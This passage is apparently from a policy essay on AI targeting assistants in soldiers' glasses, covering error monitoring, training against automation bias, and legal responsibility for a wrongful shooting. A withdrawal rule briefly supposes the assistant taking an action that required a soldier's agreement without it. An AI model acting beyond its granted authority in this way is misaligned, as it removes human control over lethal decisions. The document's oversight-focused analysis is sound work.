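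Reports still miss the most important errors, because a soldier who believes a wrong label has no reason to report it. Units therefore need a second source of evidence. Each day, reviewers could look at 100 unarmed people chosen at random from the recordings and count how many the assistant had labelled as armed. If the true rate of false labels is the expected 2 per cent, seven or more would occur by chance in about one sample in 250. If the rate had tripled to 6 per cent, seven or more would occur on about four days in ten, and almost certainly at least once within a week. The reviewers must judge whether each person is armed without seeing the label, or they may repeat the soldiers' mistake.

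That check covers only the software. To find out whether soldiers have become more likely to believe wrong cues, their unit has to plant some again in training, perhaps every few months and always after a major update. It should never plant them on operations.

Withdrawal can be partial. If the labels have become unreliable, the assistant can go back to plain outlines while the maps and radios keep working. The grounds for withdrawing a function should be in writing before the first patrol, and they should include at least these:

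- Someone fires at a person, or orders a strike, because of a wrong cue.
- The assistant takes an action that needed a soldier's agreement without having it, even once.
- The daily sample passes its limit on two days in a week.
- Soldiers in a planted test exceed the error rate that the approving officer accepted.
- Nobody can establish which software version a unit is using.

The first two should suspend the function in every unit with the same version, because the fault may be in all of them. But suspension may take away warnings that a squad in contact was using well, and an enemy who learned the rule could disguise decoys to trigger it. A commander on the spot may need authority to keep defensive warnings running, such as the alert for an incoming drone, while the label that could lead someone to shoot stays off. Restoring the label should require a corrected version and a new test with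 planted errors. A developer's assurance that the bug is gone is not enough, because the soldiers may have changed their habits in the meantime.

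## Training soldiers and keeping their unaided skills

If a planted test shows that soldiers believe too many wrong labels, the obvious remedy is training. Training has to teach calibrated trust, which means relying on the assistant about as much as its accuracy warrants. It also has to maintain soldiers' unaided skills, so they can still search a street, recognise a weapon or find their way back when the assistant is off.

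Calibrated trust does not preserve unaided skill and may erode it, because each time Sergeant Cole rightly relies on the glasses to search, he misses a chance to practice searching without them.

Being skilled without an AI doesn't guarantee knowing when to trust one either. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Experience helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but very experienced radiologists still misrated more than half of those images. The percentages do not transfer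 to soldiers, because the participants were civilians at a screen with no patient at risk, and they saw far more wrong suggestions than a working system would make.

### How a little knowledge can raise reliance

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) is the largest study of how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft-identification task that the West Point cadets did later. They also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on a two-question quiz, how much the person said they had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. Only 25 people got both quiz questions right.

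People with no background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most extensive background. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The fall at the top is smaller than it looks. With other characteristics held constant, their equation for the effect of AI background, *b*, is

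$$\text{log-odds of changing an answer} = \text{constant} + 1.289\,b - 1.547\,b^2$$

This peaks at *b* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The 16 per cent figure is for a score of 1, but the highest score in the survey's summary statistics is 0.86, for which the equation gives about 19 per cent. So the best-informed people relied on the AI about as much as those who knew nothing.

These rates also include changes prompted by both right and wrong advice, so they measure reliance rather than over-reliance. Whether the changes were correct is more useful for training. Among people who had done poorly in practice, those with little AI background corrected a mistake in about half of their changes and introduced one in the rest. For those with more background, nearly 70 per cent of changes were corrections. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose which advice to take, even if it hardly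 changes how often they take it.

The West Point study leaves unclear where soldiers fall on this curve. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets start further along it, towards good calibration. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, or about 0.39 with the original survey's weights, which is close to where reliance peaks on the fitted curve. In the survey's unadjusted averages, however, reliance peaks at around 0.2, well below the cadets' average. AI background did not predict the cadets' and civilians' errors, but the researchers tested only for a straight-line relationship, which could miss a rise followed by a fall.

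A short briefing could increase over-reliance. Suppose an instructor spends 40 minutes explaining that the software has learned from millions of pictures, then shows it finding a hidden rifleman. A soldier who would have ignored the glasses now has a reason to trust them. But she has not learned that a distant rifle is six pixels long, or that labels become less reliable in a town where few people are armed. The survey cannot show that briefings have this effect, because it only compared people who already differed in what they knew.

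Learning only by using the device has a similar weakness. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites research on drivers who had no training in their cars' driver-assistance systems. Some misunderstood or misused the systems after only a few drives. Drivers who first used a more capable system also tended to carry their trust over to other, possibly less capable ones. A soldier could similarly carry trust over from a good daytime sensor to a poorer one at night.

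General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, favours putting new technology into units as soon as it is useful, even in small quantities. He argues in a foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (2025), a collection edited by Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, that this gives leaders experience with the technology as it develops. Soldiers would find faults missed in laboratory testing. But soldiers who spend a week receiving cues that are nearly all correct mainly learn to accept them, so early use needs to include planned exposure to incorrect cues.

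### Patriot and Aegis

Military organisations also teach people to rely on automation through their default settings and drills. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Both can either wait for a person to order an engagement or fire automatically unless someone stops them.

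In 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile defence system, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. In a third incident, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system.

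In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a mode that required a person to approve the engagement, and someone approved firing on a misidentified aircraft. Requiring confirmation did not prevent these commission errors. A soldier who has only practised approving proposals quickly will probably check an assistant's proposals no better than the Patriot operators did.

The Navy gave people a larger role. On Aegis, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, even when the system could do it automatically. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

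Human judgement failed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, its crew had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The ship's Aegis system showed the airliner climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

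The contrast between the two services is useful, but less clear-cut than Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita suggest. The Navy manual they quote appeared three years after the shootdown, so it cannot establish what the Vincennes crew had learned. It also told sailors that if time was short and the aircraft had not sent the correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Teaching people to doubt their equipment does not make them cautious if they must assume the worst whenever they are unsure. The squad leader therefore needs to rehearse moving behind cover and continuing to look when she can't tell what the man on the roof is holding, instead of treating him as armed.

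These accidents may also have causes other than crew training. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding blames flaws in how the military buys and develops software, using Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot losses as cases. He also describes an earlier failure in which Patriot lost tracking precision after running continuously for too long. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Better drills in judgement would not have revealed that fault. Soldiers therefore need a list of the assistant's known faults, and its developers need to know how soldiers actually use it.

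A few accidents in two services are not enough to isolate the effect of training. The crews also worked at consoles and faced aircraft or missiles rather than people on a street. The need to rehearse refusals as well as approvals carries over best. A squad leader does not have several specialists to identify a target, but she can practise asking a soldier who sees it from a different angle before she acts.

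### Does military education help?

Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist at Fort Leavenworth, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that leaders may accept AI output without checking it, especially when they are tired or overloaded. He cites NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often, and talked less before deciding, than crews with paper checklists. A squad could similarly miss an error if everyone saw the same mark and nobody thought it worth discussing. But Hay acknowledges that nobody yet knows how strongly automation bias will affect Army units in combat.

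The main evidence on the other side comes from the West Point cadets, who followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians. They also had more doubts about AI's accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, while civilians agreed by a margin of about 27 points. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI responsibly, though that may not be the reason for the difference.

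A medical trial suggests that general instruction in AI is not enough to prevent people from being misled by its errors. Sánchez describes 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers randomly gave some of them AI suggestions with serious errors in three of six written cases, while the others received unaltered suggestions. Those given the flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately. They might have done even worse without the course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

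Officers may well accept AI output too readily and still benefit from education. The army could measure that benefit by randomly choosing half the platoons in a battalion to take a course a month before the others. Testers would give all the platoons the same planted errors before the other half took the course. The experiment would delay training for some soldiers by a month, but it would show how much the course reduced soldiers' belief in wrong labels and whether it also made them reject correct ones.

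### What happens to skills that people stop using

The war historian Lawrence Freedman argues in another foreword to *Human, Machine, War* that satellite navigation has replaced printed road maps and can leave people more helpless when it fails. An enemy can cause that failure deliberately, as jamming in Ukraine has shown. Freedman's argument is plausible, but he does not measure how much skill people have lost.

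In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when finding their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more. The drivers chose how much to use GPS, so the study does not prove that it caused the decline. The findings are relevant to a patrol that always follows a device's arrows, although infantry navigation also involves bearings and pacing, which the study did not test.

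People often cite the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example of automation weakening pilots' skills. Ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft without recognising the stall. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report concerns that automation had eroded pilots' skills, but they also describe a confusing number of alerts. We cannot tell from one crash how much each factor contributed.

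Stephen Casner and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots mostly controlled the plane by hand and scanned the instruments well, even if they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. The researchers had no record of how well the same pilots had performed these tasks years earlier, so some of the weakness may not have been a decline in skill.

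If soldiers follow the same pattern, a squad leader who loses the assistant may still shoot and use her optic well but forget where the neighbouring squad is or which windows her soldiers have checked. A marksmanship test would not detect these lapses.

The closest match to searching a street comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Detection software highlights possible growths on the screen, much as the glasses outline people. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the software arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

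The patients differed between the two periods, and Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, which should have raised the detection rate. Other changes could still explain some of the fall. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so it is unclear how much the decline harmed patients.

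A later Norwegian trial did not find a significant loss of unaided skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through more than 5,000 examinations before, during and after they used detection software. They measured how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before the software and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. Some doctors did fewer examinations in the last phase than others, and after adjustment for differences between doctors, the less experienced group's unaided rates before and after were about the same.

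Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be temporary. The trial could also have missed a real decline, because its 95 per cent confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes both a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one, and a rise to about 31 per cent.

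One possible cause of such a decline, a habit of looking around less, applies directly to soldiers. Zhou and Pedersen's team both cite an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled a shorter distance when they used detection software. A soldier who picked up that habit might look at the marked roof and search less of the street, even after the glasses failed. The doctors kept doing real examinations, but soldiers may go months without searching a street for an armed person and could lose the skill faster. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so their results are weak evidence about recruits who wear the glasses from their first day and never learn to search without them.

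### A training sequence and its costs

The times below are invented planning figures for one soldier's first year. They exclude instructors' and role players' time. No army appears to have published a costing for this kind of course.

| Training | Time per soldier | Main cost besides time |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | 16 hours | Soldiers wait longer to use the assistant |
| Real failures | 4 hours | Staff must collect and check recordings; soldiers may become too distrustful |
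| Drills with the device off or deceived | 8 hours | Less practice with the assistant working |
| Unaided tests | 2 hours, four times a year | Role players, a training area and retests |

That comes to 36 hours per soldier, or 4,320 hours for a company of 120. Commanders would have to take roughly a working week per soldier from other training.

Before putting on the glasses, soldiers should practise searching streets, identifying objects through an optic, navigating by map and compass, and keeping track of neighbouring units. A soldier who cannot judge what she sees has little choice but to believe the label. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

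Soldiers should see recordings of the assistant's real mistakes, including armed people it failed to mark, mixed with scenes it labelled correctly. They should judge each scene before the instructor gives the answer, then discuss what could have revealed any error. They need to learn the specific errors of the version they use, for example that it confuses pipes with rifles at 150 metres or misses people in the rain. When an update changes those errors, the instructor needs new recordings. The army also has to protect the recordings, because an enemy could use them to learn how to hide from the assistant or fool it.

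Showing soldiers many failures in an hour can lead them to overestimate how often the assistant is wrong. The session should therefore end with a longer run of scenes in which errors are about as common as they would be on patrol. Instructors should count both the wrong labels soldiers accept and the correct ones they reject.

Soldiers then need to practise with the assistant off, and with it running but giving wrong information. Hay recommends preparing units for AI that is denied, manipulated or incorrect, much as they already practise with maps and compasses for when GPS fails. In one drill, an instructor could switch off every display halfway through a patrol and ask the squad leader where her soldiers are. In another, the instructor could move a friendly unit's symbol 100 metres. This is harder than dealing with a blank screen, because she would have to notice that the symbol conflicts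 with a radio report or with what she can see before she knew she needed another method. Instructors should run these drills in exercises without live ammunition.

The last part is a regular test without the assistant. Sánchez proposes similar audits of doctors' unassisted competence, although nobody has yet shown that they improve safety. The Polish decline appeared within three months of the software's arrival, so three months is a reasonable starting interval for testing soldiers. Each soldier might search a training village with 20 armed figures among many unarmed ones. To pass, the soldier would need to find at least 16 of the armed figures within the time limit and mistake no more than two unarmed figures for armed ones. Separate tasks would test navigation and keeping track of other units.

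A test this short can miss a substantial loss of skill. On the search alone, a soldier who normally finds 90 per cent of armed figures would find at least 16 of the 20 about 96 per cent of the time, but one who finds 70 per cent would do so about one time in four. Commanders should therefore also compare results for a whole platoon over time. Detecting a fall in the average from 90 to 84 per cent takes about 490 armed figures in each round of testing, by the formula used earlier for planted errors. Twenty-five soldiers searching for 20 figures each would provide 500, though the platoon may need more because results from the same soldier are related.

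A soldier who fails should return to unaided practice and retake the test with different figures. Taking away the soldier's glasses on operations would be a poor penalty, because that soldier may depend on them most. Until the soldier passes, the commander can assign someone else to lead patrols where jamming is likely. If the platoon's average falls, the unit should do more of its routine training with the assistant off.

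## Keeping command responsibility clear

Good design, testing and training make it less likely that a squad leader will act on a wrong label, but sooner or later one will. Suppose she sees "armed" beside the man on the roof and, without raising her optic, orders a marksman in her squad to shoot. He fires and kills the man, a resident who was mending a water tank. Legal responsibility depends on what each person knew and could have prevented, and proving that depends largely on what the assistant recorded.

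### What the law requires of commanders

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to act, even if they never ordered a crime. Two treaties word it slightly differently, and the difference matters for a device that collects data about soldiers.

*Protocol I* (1977) supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly governs wars between states. Under Article 86, superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen, and if they failed to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches, report them, and make sure their soldiers know the law.

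The *Rome Statute* is the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. Under Article 28, a military commander is criminally responsible for a crime that the Court can try, committed by forces under his effective control, if the crime resulted from his failure to control them properly, he knew or "should have known" about it, and he failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for investigation.

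Under the Protocol, commanders can be held responsible only if they had some information. Its negotiators considered the words "should have known" and dropped them. In 2009, judges in the Court's case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, read the Rome Statute as requiring commanders to find out what their troops are doing. A commander who switched off a data feed might therefore have a defence under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute.

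The Protocol also covers "breaches" and mentions disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility, whereas the Rome Statute covers only crimes. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains in *Duty of commanders* that a commander can violate the laws of war without committing a war crime. Many mistakes with an assistant would probably be violations of this kind.

| State | Protocol I | Rome Statute |
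|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed but never ratified | Not a member |
| Australia | Ratified 1991 | Ratified 2002 |
| United Kingdom | Ratified 1998 | Ratified 2001 |
| Israel | Never joined | Not a member |

In *Command responsibility and failure to act*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards command responsibility as customary law, which binds every state, including those outside both treaties, in both international and civil wars. The Court can try citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory, though the United States rejects that power. The Court takes a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly.

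National law can also set a different standard of knowledge. Australia's criminal code replaces "should have known" with recklessness. American military law has no separate offence of command responsibility for its own officers. At the 1971 court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina over the My Lai massacre, the judge told the panel it had to find that Medina actually knew of the killings. Prosecutors can instead charge an American officer with dereliction of duty, which covers negligence.

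### The soldier's duty to verify

Article 57 of the Protocol requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. Under Article 50, they must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The Protocol does not bind the United States, but the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023, so an American squad leader has much the same duty.

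"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the duty normally includes a ten-second look through an optic, but probably not when someone is already raising a rifle.

Relying on the label alone could not satisfy this duty. In the town where only 31 per cent of "armed" labels were correct, anyone who knew that figure had reason to doubt the label. Even if the label was correct, the squad leader still had to judge whether the man was a fighter, because civilians sometimes carry rifles to guard a shop or a flock.

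### Whether the glasses need a weapons review

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine, when studying, developing, buying or adopting a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", whether it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Article 36 does not bind the United States, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974.

Glasses that label people may need review even though they do not fire anything. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022) argue in *Cyborg Soldiers* that "means of warfare" is broader than "weapon" and can include equipment that makes an attack possible. They suggest that states may need to review the accuracy of threat alerts that influence a soldier's decision to attack. Their chapter deals mostly with future brain–computer interfaces, but a red outline in a pair of glasses can influence the same decision.

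American policy may have a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that only recommends targets. A state would still be wise to review such an assistant. A review costs little compared with a test involving soldiers, and without a review the state would find it harder to show that it had taken the risk of wrong labels seriously.

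A useful review would cover how often the labels are wrong where soldiers will use them, and what happens when a wearer is wounded or surrenders. Lubell and Al-Khateeb warn that an enemy may doubt that soldiers have stopped fighting if their implants are still sending what they see to headquarters. Glasses are easier to deal with because a captor can remove them, but the software still needs a way to stop transmitting when the wearer is too badly hurt to take them off.

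The ICRC's *Warfare at the speed of thought* (2025) also raises the concern that surgically implanted interfaces could recast soldiers as components of weapon systems. Koecke argues in *Merging man and machine* (2025) that a soldier controlling a weapon through an implant would be both a combatant and part of the weapon system, because the system could not work without that soldier's brain. That argument is much weaker for a worn assistant, because another soldier could put it on and use it.

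### Who is responsible for the death on the roof?

Suppose that the town is in a war between two states, and that a battalion commander authorised the "armed" label for use there.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Marksman | The order, the shared red outline, and whatever his optic showed | His own shot |
| Squad leader | The label, and that the six earlier ones had been right | Her order |
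| Battalion commander | That 98 per cent of labels had been correct on the range | Use of the label in the town |
| State | Everything its testers, reviewers and commanders had found | Approval of the assistant |
| Developer | The label's threshold and its errors at each distance | The label's design, or its sale without a warning |

If the marksman honestly mistook the pipe for a rifle, he probably committed no war crime. An order to shoot an armed enemy is not obviously unlawful, and he had little reason to suspect that this one was. But if he recognised the pipe through his optic and fired anyway, he knowingly killed a civilian, and neither the order nor the label would excuse him.

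The squad leader is in a worse position. She could have looked but did not, which probably breached her duty to verify. Whether she committed a war crime depends on her state of mind and on the court. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and she believed the man was armed. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in Stanislav Galić's case that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That standard could matter if she knew how unreliable the labels were and ordered the shot anyway. American military law also punishes negligent homicide, so her own army could prosecute her for carelessness that would not be an international crime.

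Under the Rome Statute, a commander is responsible as a superior only for crimes his subordinates commit, so a prosecutor could not hold the battalion commander responsible on that basis if the marksman and squad leader made an honest mistake. He may still have failed in his own duties. He could have asked whether the 98 per cent figure applied to the town, which a test officer could have calculated in a few minutes.

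His position would change if soldiers had reported nine false labels to him in the week before the shooting. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a general deploys an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants. Coco reports an argument that people can be criminally responsible if they know a harmful result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The example is an AI system trained in one environment and used in another where it predictably fails, much like using the label in the town after testing it on the range.

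Even so, a commander who knows that some labels will be wrong does not necessarily know that soldiers will shoot civilians because of them. He could say that he expected his soldiers to check. That defence would be much weaker if a planted test had shown that they believed 30 per cent of wrong labels, which by the earlier calculation means they would mistake about six unarmed people in every 1,000 for gunmen.

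The state is the easiest to hold responsible because nobody has to prove which individual was guilty. Under Article 91, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. A 1907 Hague convention that does bind the United States contains nearly the same rule. But both rules require a violation, so if the squad leader had checked as carefully as she could and made a reasonable mistake, the state might owe the family nothing, though it could choose to pay.

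The developer is the hardest to hold legally responsible. A programmer who set the threshold at 0.70 would hardly be guilty of a war crime for that choice, because liability for helping someone commit a crime requires knowing about the crime and, under the Rome Statute, acting for the purpose of facilitating it. Civil claims also face serious obstacles, including military manufacturers' immunity and loopholes in product-liability law (Human Rights Watch, *Mind the Gap*, 2015).

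After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of some of the people killed sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because American law bars lawsuits over wartime combat. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

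American contractors can also defend themselves by showing that the government approved a precise design and the product matched it. They lose that defence if they concealed dangers the government did not know about. This gives a company a good reason to hand over its figures on false labels before the army approves the assistant.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument for a gap in criminal responsibility is that an AI system can cause a death that would be a crime if someone had intended it, yet leave nobody guilty. Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2016) that an autonomous weapon might destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody would be criminally liable under existing international law.

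An assistant usually leaves the choice to a soldier, so the gap should be smaller. But in the rooftop case, everyone involved could have behaved reasonably and the resident would still have died. The squad leader could have checked and still seen a rifle, the marksman could have obeyed an order that looked lawful, the commander could have relied on an honest test in a similar town, and the developer could have disclosed every known fault. Coco discusses a related "problem of many hands," in which so many people contribute to an AI system that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

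The argument is stronger when the assistant misreads a brain signal. Suppose an army lets a brain response count as a soldier's confirmation. The squad leader's brain responds to the water-tank repairman she was told to protect, the assistant interprets this as approval of a target, and a drone kills him. She never decided to attack, and Coco notes that criminal law does not hold people liable for involuntary conduct. Mantellassi and Madziwa also warn that closer links between brains and machines could make responsibility harder to attribute.

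She might still get the blame. The assistant's log would record that she confirmed the strike, although she was trying to save the man. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone who absorbs the blame for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An army that worries only about having too few people to blame could overlook the risk of blaming the nearest soldier too readily.

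### How far existing duties close the gap

The best reply is that somebody chose to let an involuntary signal trigger a weapon. Koecke reviews a system that fires a machine gun when a soldier's brain reacts to pictures, before the soldier is aware of the target. Koecke concludes that the soldier cannot meaningfully control the system, and that it therefore violates the rules on distinguishing civilians and on proportionality and is unlawful under Article 36. The article concerns implants, but its argument about control applies equally to electrodes in a helmet.

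The hypothetical detector described earlier produced about 55 false reports for each true one. A commander who connected it to an armed drone after seeing those figures would know that the drone would hit the wrong people in the ordinary course of events, which is close to intent. The people who designed, approved and authorised the system might be culpable, although the soldier whose signal it misread would be innocent.

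This reply works less well when the error was rare and the testing was honest. Then there may be no guilty person, as with some mistakes made without AI. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban, and the attack killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel but prosecuted none for war crimes, because investigators found that they had not known it was a hospital.

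AI could still make such cases more common. Jonathan Kwik argues that unpredictable AI gives users of autonomous weapons more opportunities to stay ignorant of the risk to civilians, even after an earlier incident. They can then have an incentive not to investigate. The battalion commander has the same incentive, because a planted test would give him knowledge that a prosecutor could later use against him. The Rome Statute's duty to find out reduces that incentive but does not remove it, particularly for the armies of states outside the treaty.

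The standard of care may also weaken. Courts often judge commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information. If most commanders accept the assistant's labels, accepting them may start to look reasonable. A related change could affect decisions about proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) fears that software will turn this judgement into arithmetic, for instance by comparing expected deaths with a preset limit on how many civilians an attack may kill. A squad leader whose glasses showed "expected civilian harm: 0.3" might not ask who lived in the building.

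Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, add that people often regard advisory software as fairly harmless because a human makes the decision. They argue that system errors, cognitive biases and speed can distort that human's oversight. Their case study, Israel's reported use of targeting software since October 2023, mainly concerns planned attacks, where staff usually have more time and information than a squad leader in the street.

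Proposals for closing the gap differ in whom they would hold responsible. Crootof would develop a law of "war torts" under which states are responsible for the serious harm that autonomous weapons cause. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, reject strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and want judges to adapt command responsibility and the rules for people who assist a crime. The adapted rules could cover a commander who ignored warnings. But judges can adapt them only to a limited extent, because it is unfair to punish people for something that was not a crime when they did it.

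State compensation is the better remedy for honest mistakes, since the family needs help whether or not a culprit is found. Criminal law is better suited to people who hid or ignored a fault. Existing duties cover most of these cases, but armies often fail to decide in advance who has which duty.

The army could require a one-page authorisation for each function before soldiers use it. The page would list the officer who approved the function, the place and software version covered, the measured rates of false and missed labels, the error rate the officer accepted, and an expiry date. The battalion commander could not sign such a page for the town without asking for the town's figures. Refusing to sign would also give an officer a clear way to stop the function.

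### What a commander should know about a tired soldier

Bio-signals could give commanders more information about their soldiers, and with it more responsibility. Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest that continuous data from soldiers' brains could one day reveal that someone was about to break the law. A commander who had this data and did not intervene might meet the "should have known" standard. They also argue that if a commander changed a soldier's behaviour remotely, for instance through brain stimulation, this might be equivalent to giving an order.

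Suppose the platoon leader's screen marks the squad leader as exhausted at 17:40 and she orders the shot at 18:05. The platoon leader then has 25 minutes to put her deputy in charge. But he can infer from her fatigue only that she is more likely to make a mistake, not that she is about to commit a war crime, so it would be hard to convict him under the Rome Statute. His failure to act could still breach the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, or amount to dereliction of duty in his own army.

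He would also have been responsible only for measures within his power. Suppose that 20 soldiers in a company of 120 are exhausted, and that the assistant flags 80 per cent of exhausted soldiers and 10 per cent of the rest. The company commander would receive 26 alerts, 16 of them correct. If only six rested soldiers were available as replacements, the commander would have to choose whom to replace. The commander could reasonably start with leaders who could order a strike, and a short note of the reason would help to show that the commander had read the alerts.

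The first objection to giving commanders this data is that a signed consent form does not show that a soldier chose freely, since soldiers who refuse a sensor may fear losing a post or a promotion. *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, published by Bioethics Today, adds that even people who agree to use AI systems that read and adjust brain activity may not know what the algorithm has inferred or how it is influencing them. This problem is much smaller for a sensor that only estimates fatigue, but its wearer still cannot check the estimate.

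Mantellassi and Madziwa also warn of undue surveillance and of discrimination based on neural data. A platoon leader might pass over the squad leader for promotion because her stress readings were high, even if she made good decisions. If soldiers expected that, some would loosen their electrodes before a hard day, making the readings less reliable when commanders most needed them.

The resident on the roof, however, never agreed to let an exhausted soldier decide whether he was dangerous. His interest in staying alive justifies some loss of the soldier's privacy. But monitoring has to improve decisions enough to justify that loss, and current sensors have trouble distinguishing fatigue from heat, fear and running. The platoon leader can learn from the duty roster that his squad leader has been awake for nineteen hours.

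For now, a commander should see how long each soldier has been awake and, where practical, the result of a short reaction test. If sensors improve, the commander's screen could show only "fit", "rest soon" or "relieve now". Medical staff would keep the underlying signals, the soldier would see the same status as the commander, and the army would ban the use of that status in promotion decisions. The commander could not examine a doubtful reading, but could still radio the soldier and ask her a few questions.

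An army should not refuse to collect fatigue information merely to protect its commanders from knowing too much. If it refuses because the sensors are poor or too intrusive, it should record that reason and give commanders another way to find out who needs rest.

### The record needed to reconstruct a decision

After the shooting, investigators would need to know what the assistant showed and what the squad leader did in response. Her memory would not be enough, since she might sincerely remember seeing a rifle when she had seen only the word "rifle" on her display. An adequate record would contain at least the following.

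| Entry | What it might contain in the rooftop case |
|---|---|
| Sensed | The thermal picture, the time, the distance and the direction of the camera |
| Displayed | The red outline, how long it was visible, and anything the assistant had hidden |
| Advised | The label "armed", its score of 0.71 and the threshold of 0.70 |
| Confirmed | Who gave the order, whether by voice or button, and how many seconds after the label appeared |
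| Software version | The exact program and settings on the squad leader's device |
| Mode | What the assistant could do without asking, and whether it had changed the display because of a fatigue reading |

If she gave her order 1.4 seconds after the label appeared, she had no time to check it properly. If she gave it after 40 seconds, she might have looked carefully and still made a mistake. The developer and the battalion commander would see from the score that the label only just passed its threshold. Each shared mark should also record which device produced it, so that investigators don't mistake the platoon leader's copy for a second sighting.

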